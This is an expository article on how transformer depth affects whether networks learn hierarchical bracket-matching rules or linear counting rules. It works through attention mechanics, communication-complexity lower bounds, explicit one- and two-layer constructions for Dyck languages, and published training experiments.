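# Network depth and the learning of hierarchical rules in transformers

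## Layers, brackets and training data that fit two rules

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The network is a stack of layers with the same form but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Network depth is the number of attention layers in the stack.

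A network receives a sentence as a flat string, but the sentence's grammar is nested, with clauses inside other clauses. The network may learn a hierarchical rule, which is defined over that nested structure, or a linear rule, which is defined over the counts or order of tokens. Network depth affects which kind it learns. Some researchers ask what a network of a given depth could compute with perfectly chosen weights, while others train networks and examine what they do. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

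The word "depth" is ambiguous because it can refer to layers or to nesting. Nesting depth is the number of brackets or clauses open at a given point in the sequence. The same paper can use both senses. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) define depth in their glossary as a count of open brackets, and elsewhere compare models by "model depth", meaning layers. The two quantities are independent, so a one-layer network can take a string with a nesting depth of ten as input.

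### Inside one attention layer

The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A learned table supplies one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Attention ends in a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a single layer without position vectors could not distinguish `()` from `)(`. Vaswani and colleagues encoded position with sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used a single number, the position divided by the length of the string.

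Three learned matrices then turn the vector at each position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j (multiply entry by entry, then add) gives a score sᵢⱼ, which governs how much position i takes from position j. Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's length, since they suspected that very large scores would slow learning. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

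αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The output of attention at position i is the average of the values under those weights:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Many models add a mask that sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so position i draws only on itself and earlier positions. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and a further matrix combines the heads' outputs.

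After attention comes the feedforward step, a small network that works on each position separately. It multiplies by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by another matrix. This step can compute quite complicated functions of whatever attention has gathered at a position, but it moves nothing from one position to another. (Most models also add the input of each step back to its output and rescale the result, which helps training.)

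Suppose the string `(()(` is followed by an end marker, and that one head, at the end marker, gives all five tokens the same score, so each has a weight of 1/5. Let the value be +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for the end marker. The average is then 2/5, and it would be 0 for any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The layer can therefore check whether the counts are equal by testing for zero in the feedforward step. However, the average doesn't depend on the order of the brackets, so `)(` also gives 0.

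A one-layer transformer has one attention step followed by one feedforward step, and its answer is read off at the last token. That token therefore receives information from the rest of the string only through one weighted average per attention head. How much information these averages can carry depends on the product of the network's width (roughly, the number of entries in each vector), the number of heads and the bits of precision in each number. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) base their proofs about one-layer transformers on these quantities in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*.

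A second layer repeats the procedure with new weights, taking the vectors produced by the first layer as its inputs. The value at position j depends on only one token and its place in the string in the first layer, but in the second it can depend on everything up to position j. For example, if the +1/−1 head is given a mask and run at every position, its output at position j is the surplus of opening brackets so far, divided by the number of tokens so far. A negative output means that a closing bracket has come too early, and a second layer can check all positions for negative outputs. Yao and colleagues construct a similar two-layer network, in which the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second uses those depths to find the most recent bracket still open.

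### Brackets in place of clauses

Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings with one type of bracket. It contains `()`, `(())` and `()()`, but not `)(` or `(()`. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, the nesting depth after j symbols is o(j) − c(j). A string of length n belongs to Dyck-1 if o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j and o(n) = c(n), so that the nesting depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

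Counting is not enough when there is more than one type of bracket. In `([)]`, each type has as many closing brackets as opening ones and no closing bracket comes before its partner, but the round and square pairs cross. The standard check uses a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top item. The string passes if every closing bracket has the same type as the item it removes and the stack ends up empty. With only one type of bracket, a counter can replace the stack.

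*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version with a depth limit, Dyck-(k, D), which contains the balanced strings with k types of bracket and a nesting depth of at most D. The string `([])()` belongs to Dyck-(2, 2), since at most two of its brackets are open at once. The limit makes the problem much easier. With two types of bracket and a maximum depth of two, the stack has only seven possible contents (empty, one bracket of either type, or one of four ordered pairs), so a machine with a small, fixed number of states can check strings of any length. Without a limit, the memory needed grows with the nesting depth. A claim that a network "cannot handle nesting" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these languages it concerns.

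There are two reasons to study brackets. First, linguists have long described nested phrase structure with context-free grammars, and a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger shows that one can build the language of any such grammar from a Dyck language by filtering it with a finite-state machine and relabelling the symbols. Second, English agreement looks much like bracket matching. In "The keys that the man holds are old", the plural "keys" opens a dependency that only a plural verb can close. Before that verb appears, "man" opens a singular dependency and "holds" closes it. The order is plural, singular, singular, plural, which is the pattern of `([])`.

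The limit on nesting depth also has a basis in natural language. Hewitt and colleagues cite corpus studies in which centre-embedding, where one clause interrupts another as in the example above, rarely goes more than three levels deep.

The analogy between brackets and English grammar is loose in at least one way that matters for learning. A bracket's symbol identifies its type and whether it opens or closes, but a learner of English has to work out which noun goes with which verb.

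### Data that fit two rules

Any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one rule. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with an invented word. Someone who learns that a blue triangle is a "blick" may conclude that the word means "triangle" or "blue object", since the example fits both. An inductive bias is whatever leads the learner to prefer one rule over the other. Researchers can reveal this bias by training the learner only on examples that fit both rules, then testing it on examples where the rules disagree.

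The main test was forming English yes/no questions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, by Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, gives the example "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A hierarchical rule produces this question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, produces the same question, so the example fits both rules. Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the questions that would settle which rule English uses, yet all learn the hierarchical one.

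The two rules produce different questions when the relative clause attaches to the subject. The hierarchical rule turns "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule turns it into the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

McCoy and colleagues left every question of this kind out of training but kept the corresponding statements. Half of the task was to copy a sentence, and the copying examples included relative clauses on the subject. The held-out sentences were therefore of a familiar type and only their questions were new, so a wrong answer is hard to attribute to unfamiliar input.

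In-distribution inputs are the kind that appears in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are the kind left out, on which the two rules disagree. OOD accuracy is the share of OOD inputs for which a network gives the same answer as the hierarchical rule.

Li and colleagues carried the method over to Dyck-1. Their networks take in a string of brackets and either accept or reject it, and three rules matter for what those networks do:

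- NESTED accepts a string if its counts are equal and no closing bracket comes before its partner. This is membership in Dyck-1, and it is the hierarchical rule.
- EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, in any order. This is the linear rule.
- FIRST-SYMBOL accepts a string if its first symbol is an opening bracket. It is a crude heuristic, and it matters because some trained networks turned out to follow it on unfamiliar strings.

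| String | NESTED | EQUAL-COUNT | FIRST-SYMBOL | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | accept | training |
| `())(` | reject | accept | accept | held out |
| `)(()` | reject | accept | reject | held out |

Half of the training strings satisfy both NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, and half satisfy neither, so a network can score 100% in-distribution with either rule. FIRST-SYMBOL alone would score roughly 75%, because it is right about every string that should be accepted but wrong about half of the others. Li and colleagues made the held-out strings by shuffling equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarding any nested results.

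A score alone may not show which rule a network follows. No string satisfies NESTED and fails EQUAL-COUNT, so the correct answer to every held-out string is "reject". A network that follows NESTED scores 100% and one that follows EQUAL-COUNT scores 0%, but a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would also score 100%. About 55% of the held-out strings begin with a closing bracket, so a network that always applies FIRST-SYMBOL scores about 55%, which looks like guessing. Telling these cases apart requires checking the answers string by string.

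The English task allows many more kinds of error. McCoy and colleagues found that their networks often garbled the later part of a question, so they scored only its first word, which is enough to distinguish the two rules. For most of their models, that word was one of the two candidate auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score indicates the linear rule rather than general confusion.

### Limits and preferences

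A network that gets 0% on the held-out brackets may have a representational limit, meaning that no setting of the weights makes a network of that depth and size compute NESTED. Or it may have a learned preference, meaning that suitable weights exist but the network learned EQUAL-COUNT, which fits the training data equally well. These explanations need different kinds of evidence. Showing a limit takes a proof, because no number of training runs can cover every possible setting of the weights.

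A successful training run, however, can rule out a limit, at least for inputs of the length tested. McCoy and colleagues used this to check their own results, which came from two kinds of non-transformer networks. Recurrent networks read a sentence word by word and update a stored vector, while tree-based networks combine words along the branches of the correct parse tree. After ambiguous training, a plain recurrent network almost always moved the first auxiliary, and a fully tree-based one almost always moved the auxiliary of the main clause. When the researchers retrained both on unambiguous questions, each reached 100% first-word accuracy on the linear rule and on the hierarchical one, which showed that the earlier difference was a preference and not an inability to learn the other rule.

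A network may fail to learn the hierarchical rule for several reasons other than a limit on what it can learn. The simplest is that a network that has settled on EQUAL-COUNT makes no mistakes on ambiguous data, so the training signal does little to change the rule it uses. Training may also have stopped too soon. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, revisited English tasks on which earlier studies had reported OOD accuracy below 20% for transformers, and longer training alone raised the average to 80%. Ahuja and colleagues found that what the network has to predict during training also matters. Results can also depend on the seed, which sets the random initial weights and data order. In one of McCoy and colleagues' architectures, OOD accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% between runs that differed only in their seed.

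Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that proving suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Proving that none exist does guarantee failure, but such results typically describe how large a network must be as its input grows, and they may not apply to inputs of ordinary length. The group's own bound for a one-layer recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers at 64 bits each, for example, applies only to sequences of more than 8,000 symbols.

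None of the 90 one-layer transformers that Li and colleagues trained in the bracket experiments learned NESTED. One layer may be unable to compute the rule for strings of up to 40 symbols, or it may be able to, but training may favor EQUAL-COUNT, which also fitted every training example. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what a single attention step can compute about nesting.

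## What a one-layer transformer can and cannot compute about nesting

The claim that one-layer transformers cannot represent nesting can mean at least three things. The first is that the attention weights in a first layer cannot depend on nesting depth, which is true for networks of any size. The second is that a one-layer network of fixed size makes mistakes once its inputs are long enough, which is also true. The third is that no one-layer network, however large, can compute NESTED even for strings of one fixed length, which is false. The one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained had a width of 64 and were given at most 40 brackets, so the relevant question is whether a network of that size can compute NESTED for strings up to that length.

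### What first-layer attention can depend on

A head scores position j by comparing the end marker's query with the key at j. In the first layer, that key depends only on j and the token there. The query depends only on the end marker and its position, which indicates the string's length but nothing about its brackets. An opening bracket at position 5 therefore gets the same score whether it sits inside four other brackets or none.

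The other brackets do affect the final weights, because softmax divides every exponential by their total. But that total is the same for all positions, so it cancels in a comparison of any two of them:

αⱼ / αₖ = exp(sⱼ − sₖ)

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the end marker's scores for positions j and k. The ratio depends only on these two positions and the tokens at them.

The strings `))((()` and `()))((` each have three opening and three closing brackets, with a closing bracket at position 2 and an opening bracket at position 5. The nesting depths at positions 2 and 5 are −2 and 1 in the first string, and 0 and −1 in the second. A head that marked the places where nesting has failed would have to give more weight to position 2 in the first string and to position 5 in the second, but the ratio of the two weights is the same in both. Extra width, heads or precision would not help, because the argument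 does not depend on them.

Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention at the end marker separates positions with negative nesting depth from the rest. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. The argument above doesn't rule out a head that meets this looser standard, yet they found none in the first layer of any model. They suggest this may be why their one-layer networks never learned NESTED.

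The explanation is incomplete, because a network can compute nesting without attending to it. Attention only has to deliver enough information about the brackets for the feedforward step to compute the nesting. Li and colleagues themselves cite a proof that a transformer can check brackets with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight. A one-layer network is therefore limited by how much information gets through the attention step.

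### Why the network has to grow with its input

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, reports that a one-layer transformer cannot recognise Dyck languages if its size grows more slowly than the length of the input. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved this using communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input.

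Call the two people Alice and Bob. They both know every weight in the network and can do any amount of private calculation, but each sees only some of the brackets. They want to find out what the network would answer. Let N be the length of the string, p the number of bits in each number, H the number of heads and m the number of entries in each head's output. Logarithms are to base 2. Since both know the end marker and therefore its query, they can proceed as follows for each head:

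1. Alice and Bob each compute the scores of their own tokens and exchange their largest scores, which costs 2p bits. They subtract the larger of the two from every score. This leaves the attention weights unchanged and keeps every exponential between 0 and 1.
2. Each adds up the exponentials of their own tokens, and they exchange the two sums at a cost of 2(p + log N) bits. Together the sums give the denominator of the softmax.
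3. Each now knows the exact weights of their own tokens and adds up the corresponding weighted values. They exchange these partial sums, each of which has m entries of 2p bits. The total of the two is the head's output.

After doing this for all heads, they can run the feedforward step without further communication. Bhattamishra and colleagues put the total communication at 3m(p + log N)H bits. Their count is slightly off as written, since a two-way exchange in the last step takes 4mp bits per head, which exceeds the per-head total of 3m(p + log N) when p is greater than 3 log N. But only Alice needs the result, so Bob can send his partial sum without receiving hers. That step then takes 2mp bits, and the published total holds for any m of at least four.

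The method works for every way of dividing the tokens, because a sum can be split into any two groups of terms. It also places no restriction on what comes before or after attention, so the position vectors can be arbitrary and the feedforward step can be any function. So if a task requires Alice and Bob to exchange more bits than the network's size allows, no choice of weights makes the network perform it.

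Bhattamishra and colleagues then asked how many bits bracket matching requires. They used Dyck-(2, 2), which has two types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of two, and gave Alice the odd positions and Bob the even ones. After every odd position in a Dyck-(2, 2) string, the nesting depth is an odd number between zero and two, so exactly one bracket is open. Alice's symbols therefore determine Bob's. If her next symbol is an opening bracket, Bob's symbol just before it must have closed the open bracket. If her next symbol is a closing bracket, Bob's must have opened a bracket of the same type.

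There are 2ᴺ⁻¹ such strings of length N. Suppose two of them led to exactly the same exchange of messages. Alice's half of one string and Bob's half of the other would then lead to that exchange too, and the pair would accept the mixed string. But the mixed string is not in the language, since Alice's half fits only one half of Bob's. Every string therefore needs an exchange of its own, which takes at least N − 1 bits. Combining this with the cost of simulating the network gives the published bound:

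mH ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N))

### The same bound with one type of bracket

NESTED concerns strings with one type of bracket, so it needs a separate argument. That argument can start from set disjointness, a standard problem in communication complexity. Alice and Bob each hold a list of k bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. Any method that is always correct requires them to exchange at least k bits.

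Alice and Bob could solve this problem with a one-layer network that computes NESTED. They begin the input string with an opening bracket, which raises the nesting depth to 1, and then add a block of four brackets for each position in their lists. Bob writes the first and last brackets of the block, and Alice writes the middle two. Each writes an opening and then a closing bracket for a 0, and a closing and then an opening bracket for a 1. They end the string with a closing bracket.

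| Bob's bit | Alice's bit | Block | Nesting depth after each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | `(())` | 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | `()()` | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | `)()(` | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | `))((` | 0, −1, 0, 1 |

Every block returns to a nesting depth of 1, so the blocks do not interfere with one another. The nesting depth falls below zero only in a block where both bits are 1. The string therefore satisfies NESTED exactly when Alice and Bob have no 1 in common. Its length is N = 4k + 2, so they must exchange at least (N − 2)/4 bits, and the bound becomes

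mH ≥ (N − 2) / (12(p + log N))

This bound is about four times weaker than the published one for two types of bracket, and it uses strings with a nesting depth of three instead of two. However, it isolates nesting from counting, because EQUAL-COUNT accepts all of these strings. With the symbols divided the same way, checking the counts alone takes only about log N bits, because Alice can send Bob the surplus of opening brackets among her symbols.

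The reduction also shows that the errors of a small network are not confined to a few odd strings. Disjointness still requires a number of bits proportional to k if Alice and Bob may toss coins and answer wrongly a third of the time. A standard minimax argument then implies that there is some distribution of these bracket strings on which every sufficiently small network gets a constant share wrong. (That distribution may look nothing like ordinary training data.)

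Bhattamishra and colleagues' argument for two types of bracket can also be adapted to NESTED. Consider the strings with one type of bracket and a nesting depth of at most two, where Alice again holds the odd positions. If two such strings differ, one of the two ways of mixing their halves gives a string whose depth falls to −1 at the first place where Alice's symbols differ. There are 2^(N/2 − 1) of these strings, so the requirement is N/2 − 1 bits. This is twice the figure from disjointness, although some of the mixed strings now have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

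Deeper networks still need resources that grow with N. Yao and colleagues studied hard attention, in which a head copies the value from its highest-scoring position instead of averaging. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, such a transformer needs precision that grows at least in proportion to log N to recognise even bounded bracket languages. With one layer, the information passing through attention has to grow in proportion to N, but adding a second layer makes logarithmic growth enough.

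This form of the communication argument does not extend to two layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that no comparably short exchange can reproduce every two-layer transformer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) notes in its literature review that most results of this type concern single-layer models.

### A one-layer network that computes NESTED

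The bound does not rule out a one-layer network whose width grows with the length of its input, and the weights of such a network can be written down explicitly. For a fixed length n, attention delivers a separate record of each bracket to the end marker, and the feedforward step then computes the nesting depth at every position.

A one-layer transformer can record which bracket stands at each position by letting the value record the position and the attention weight record the token. The value cannot record both by holding +1 in coordinate j for an opening bracket at position j and −1 for a closing bracket. The network adds the token's vector to the position's vector and multiplies the sum by a matrix, so the token contributes the same vector to the value at every position and cannot flip the sign of only coordinate j.

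The end marker's query gives a score of 0 to an opening bracket and to the marker itself, and a score of ln 2 (about 0.69) to a closing bracket. The exponentials wⱼ are then 1 for an opening bracket and 2 for a closing one. The value at position j has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, with coordinate n + 1 reserved for the end marker. If Z is the sum of all the exponentials, the attention output has

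aⱼ = wⱼ / Z in coordinate j, and aₙ₊₁ = 1 / Z in the last coordinate.

The quantity 3 − 2wⱼ equals +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing bracket. Adding it up over the first j symbols gives the nesting depth dⱼ. Dividing by Z turns this into a sum of coordinates that the network already has:

dⱼ / Z = 3j · aₙ₊₁ − 2(a₁ + … + aⱼ)

The coefficients are fixed numbers, so the first matrix of the feedforward step can compute this sum for every j. One feedforward unit per position outputs max(0, −dⱼ/Z), which is positive only if the nesting depth is negative there. Another unit outputs max(0, dₙ/Z), which is positive only if some bracket is still open at the end. The second matrix adds up the units' outputs, and the network accepts the string if the total is zero.

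For both `())(` and `(())`, the exponentials of the four brackets add up to 6 and the end marker contributes 1, so Z = 7.

| String | Attention output | d₁/Z | d₂/Z | d₃/Z | d₄/Z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | 1/7, 2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 | −1/7 | 0 | reject |
| `(())` | 1/7, 1/7, 2/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 | accept |

The third test on `())(` gives 9 × 1/7 − 2 × (1/7 + 2/7 + 2/7) = −1/7. The corresponding unit is positive, and the network rejects the string even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. This is consistent with the limit on first-layer attention, because the attention weights depend only on whether a bracket opens or closes, and nesting depth first appears in the feedforward step.

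The construction uses n + 1 coordinates and n + 1 feedforward units. The nesting depth is even after an even number of symbols, so it can first drop below zero only at an odd position. Positions 2 and 3 can therefore share a coordinate, as can 4 and 5, and so on, which saves about half of the coordinates. Strings of varying length also require a coordinate that only the end marker's token writes to and a second head, like the +1/−1 head described earlier, to check the final count.

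This construction shows that one layer can compute NESTED at any fixed length. It does not give a single network that handles every length, because a longer string needs new coordinates and new feedforward units, and the existing weights do not help process it. A width proportional to N is enough, which nearly matches the lower bound, proportional to N/(p + log N).

### Networks with no feedforward step

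Some published results appear to contradict this, because they show that one layer fails at certain tasks even with unlimited heads. Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, studied four tasks and asked how many attention layers each one requires:

- Sequence classification requires the network to memorise a separate label for each sequence in a fixed collection. One layer is enough if it has as many heads as the sequence has tokens.
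- In-context question answering gives the network a list of questions and answers, then repeats one of the questions. The pairings change from one input to the next, so the network has to look up the answer in the list. One layer always fails on some input, and two layers with one head each are enough.
- Template matching requires the network to classify a sequence by its pattern of repetitions. For example, AAB and CCD belong to the same class, while ABB belongs to another. Again, one layer fails and two are enough.
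- In-context template matching combines the previous two tasks. The network has to find an earlier example with the same pattern and copy its answer. Three layers are enough.

In the paper's experiments, three-layer networks learned the combined task perfectly, while two-layer networks stayed at chance level. This is evidence about what the networks learn in training, and the paper does not prove that two layers cannot compute the task.

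Chen and Zou's proofs concern a simplified transformer that has no feedforward step, replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and uses a linear classifier to read the answer from the last token. With only one layer, this network computes the final score by adding up a separate contribution from each position, and no later step can respond to a combination of tokens.

That simplified network cannot compute NESTED either, as the blocks from the disjointness argument show. Consider four strings of length ten:

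- `(()())()()` and `()()(()())` satisfy NESTED.
- `())(((()))` and `((())))(()` do not, although their counts are equal.

At every position, the two nested strings contain the same two symbols between them as the other two strings. If each position contributes separately to the score, the two pairs must have the same total score. To separate them, the network would have to score both nested strings above some threshold and both of the others at or below it, which is impossible when the totals are equal. More heads do not help, because their sum still consists of a separate contribution from each position.

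A single softmax head with no feedforward step also fails on the same four strings, because multiplying by the positive denominator turns the decision back into a sum over positions. With several softmax heads, the denominators differ, so this step no longer works. Chen and Zou face the same difficulty with their question-answering result, which they extend to softmax for one head but leave open for several.

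In a standard transformer with a fixed input length, a single attention step can gather tokens and a sufficiently large feedforward step can then compare them. The tasks that Chen and Zou describe therefore do not establish a minimum number of layers for standard transformers, although they require more than one layer if attention has to do all the computation.

### Unlimited precision

The communication argument relies on counting bits, so it doesn't apply to an idealised network whose numbers have infinitely many digits. Attention in such a network could encode an entire string in one number. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that a sufficiently large feedforward step could then compute any function of the string. A useful bound for these networks therefore has to limit the size of the feedforward step.

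His method relies on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of yes/no functions can label in every possible way. He treats one part of the string as the input and the other part as parameters, so each choice of the second part turns the network into a different yes/no function of the first. If the width and the feedforward step are both small, these functions involve few parameters and few arithmetic operations, and a known theorem limits the VC dimension of such a family.

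Kozachinskiy applied this to two tasks. In function composition, the network receives the values of a function φ on the numbers 1 to n and must decide whether φ(φ(1)) equals 1. The second task is to decide whether any two integers in a list sum to zero. For both, he proved that either the width or the number of feedforward units must grow at least as fast as some power of n, whatever the precision.

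His note does not cover bracket strings, but the proof for the second task uses disjointness, and the blocks above fit into it directly. If Alice has a single 1, in block i, the string satisfies NESTED exactly when Bob's bit i is 0. Alice has k such inputs, and Bob's bits can produce any pattern of answers to them, so the VC dimension is at least k. A one-head network with unlimited precision therefore still needs its width or its feedforward step to grow with the length of the string to compute NESTED.

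By contrast, a one-layer network with unlimited precision, constant width and a constant-size feedforward step can recognise palindromes of any given length. Attention computes the difference between the first and last symbols, plus a tenth of the difference between the second and second-last, and so on, and the total is zero only if every pair matches. The pairs in a palindrome are nested just as brackets are, but their positions alone determine which symbols belong together. Nested pairing is therefore not enough to make a task hard for one layer. NESTED is hard because the nesting is latent, meaning that the network has to work out which brackets belong together from the other brackets in the string.

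### The bound at ordinary lengths

The lower bound has little force at the lengths that researchers use in experiments. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the heads share a total width of 64, so mH = 64. Assume 32-bit numbers, a common choice. For strings of 40 brackets, the amount of information that can pass through attention is at most

3 × 64 × (32 + log 40) ≈ 7,200 bits.

A string of 40 brackets contains only 40 bits, so Alice could send Bob her entire half many times over, and the bound excludes nothing at this length. The disjointness argument first rules out a network of this size at about 36,000 tokens. The adapted version of the published argument lowers that to about 17,700, and the published bound itself, which is for two types of bracket, applies from about 8,700.

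The construction comes close to proving that suitable weights exist, which a bound that excludes nothing does not do. At length 40 it needs 41 coordinates, or 22 if neighbouring positions share them, and both fit within a width of 64. The smallest difference its feedforward units have to detect is 1/81, far larger than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

The construction differs from the trained networks in a few details. Adding each step's input back to its output is harmless at a fixed length, because the end marker's own vector never changes and the feedforward step can subtract it. With varying lengths and the usual rescaling of vectors, the weights would need further adjustment. A representational limit at this size therefore looks unlikely, though the argument does not strictly rule one out for the trained networks' exact architecture.

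### Training one layer on brackets that separate the rules

If one-layer networks can compute NESTED at these lengths, they might learn it from data that EQUAL-COUNT does not fit. The closest published test is by Bhattamishra and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise Dyck-(2, 2) at lengths from 20 to 400. Half of the strings were balanced. The researchers made the other half by changing between one symbol and a tenth of the symbols in balanced strings, switching either a bracket's type or its direction (opening or closing). They trained each network on up to 16 million fresh examples and tried a range of learning rates.

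A one-layer transformer of width 256 was almost perfect on strings up to length 100 but did worse on longer ones. A two-layer transformer of width only 64 and a small recurrent network were both almost perfect up to length 400.

The lower bound cannot explain the one-layer network's difficulty with the task, because the task requires only 399 bits to pass through attention at length 400. With 32-bit numbers and a total width of 256, about 31,000 bits can pass through.

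The success up to length 100 is also hard to interpret, because counting brackets is enough to answer most of the test correctly. Changing one symbol in a balanced string always leaves at least one type of bracket with unequal numbers of opening and closing symbols. Two random changes cancel out in only about a fifth of cases. At length 20, where each unbalanced string has one or two changed symbols, a network that only compared the counts for each type would get about 95% of answers right. It would do even better on longer strings, where cancellation is rarer.

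So high accuracy on these strings is weak evidence that a network has learned nesting. Low accuracy may also have a cause other than nesting. A one-layer network may do poorly at length 400 because changing one bracket out of 400 shifts its attention averages only slightly. Unbalanced strings whose counts are all equal, like those in the disjointness argument, would test nesting more directly.

The experiment shows that the one-layer network learned much more slowly than the two-layer and recurrent networks, even at the lengths where it eventually became almost perfect. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution against treating its results at longer lengths as outright failures, since a larger network or more training might have succeeded.

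## What a second layer and further layers add

The one-layer network for NESTED works for strings of only one length, because its end marker has to run a separate test for every position. With two layers, each position can run its own test and the end marker can collect the results, so the same weights work for strings of any length.

### Counting in two layers

The two-layer algorithm for Dyck-1 uses a mask and has four steps:

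1. In layer one, the +1/−1 head that compares the counts runs at every position, with equal scores. Its result at the i-th bracket is dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the nesting depth after i symbols.
2. The feedforward step of layer one computes max(0, −dᵢ/i). This flag is positive wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, and zero everywhere else.
3. In layer two, the end marker averages the flags at all positions, again with equal scores.
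4. The final feedforward step accepts the string if this average is zero and the end marker's own result from layer one is zero too.

For `())(`, layer one produces these numbers:

| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average so far | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The average flag over the five tokens is 1/15, so the network rejects the string even though its counts are equal. For `(())`, the averages are 1, 1, 1/3, 0 and 0. Every flag is 0, so the network accepts the string.

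The width doesn't grow with the length of the string, because every position uses the same feedforward unit. For a longer string, the model applies that unit more times but needs no new weights.

Precision does have to grow with the number of brackets. The smallest signal comes from strings like `()())(`, where the nesting depth first falls below zero at the second-to-last bracket. With N brackets, the only flag is 1/(N − 1), and averaging it over N + 1 tokens leaves 1/(N² − 1). Distinguishing this from zero takes about 2 log₂ N binary places, which is 11 for 40 brackets and 20 for 1,000.

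Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that a k-layer transformer recognises a language exactly when a formula with k levels of counting defines it. The result covers transformers that have a mask, a start token and no position vectors, and that round every number to a fixed number of bits except for the sums inside attention. The paper's formula for Dyck-1 requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and zero positions at which the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The second condition counts positions by comparing other counts, so the formula has two levels of counting.

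One level of counting is not enough for Dyck-1, because its result can depend only on the totals and the last symbol, which are the same for the balanced string `(())` and the unbalanced string `)(()`. Two layers are therefore the minimum in this model, whatever the width. The one-layer network for a fixed length avoids this limit because its position vectors give each bracket its own coordinate.

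Constant width also allows an estimate of how many examples learning would take. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) start from a counting program for Dyck-1 with nine variables. They give it seven layers, one for each operation, which is more than it needs. A transformer that runs a program with m variables needs a width of at most 2m plus a constant, at any input length. For a procedure that draws random weights until it finds some that fit all the training data, they derive a bound on the number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width. However, the bound guarantees low error only on strings of the kind seen in training. If those strings fit both NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, a network that has learned either rule meets the guarantee.

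### Finding the partner of a closing bracket

If there are several types of bracket, a network that ran the two-layer algorithm separately for each type would accept crossed pairs such as `([)]`. To reject them, the network has to compare the type of each closing bracket with the type of the bracket it closes.

Published constructions handle two tasks. In recognition, the network accepts or rejects a complete string. In generation, it reads the beginning of a valid string and predicts which symbols may come next. Because that beginning is already valid, generation requires less checking.

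The two-layer network of Yao and colleagues generates Dyck-(k, D), which has k types of bracket nested up to D deep. Its first layer computes dᵢ/i, as above. This value is awkward for matching brackets because it changes with position even when the nesting depth is the same. The feedforward step removes the division by i with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length and so preserves only its direction. A nesting depth of d becomes a vector u pointing in the direction (D + 2 − d, d).

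In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

20D² (uᵢ · uⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

where n is the length of the input and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The highest score goes to the most recent opening bracket with the same nesting depth as position i. This bracket must still be open. If it had closed, the nesting depth would have fallen, and only a later opening bracket could have restored it. After `([]`, for example, the nesting depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at that depth is the round one at the start. The next closing bracket must therefore be round.

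The term j/n differs by only 1/n between neighbouring positions, so this network also needs precision that grows with log n. Its width grows only with log k, which is enough to encode the bracket's type.

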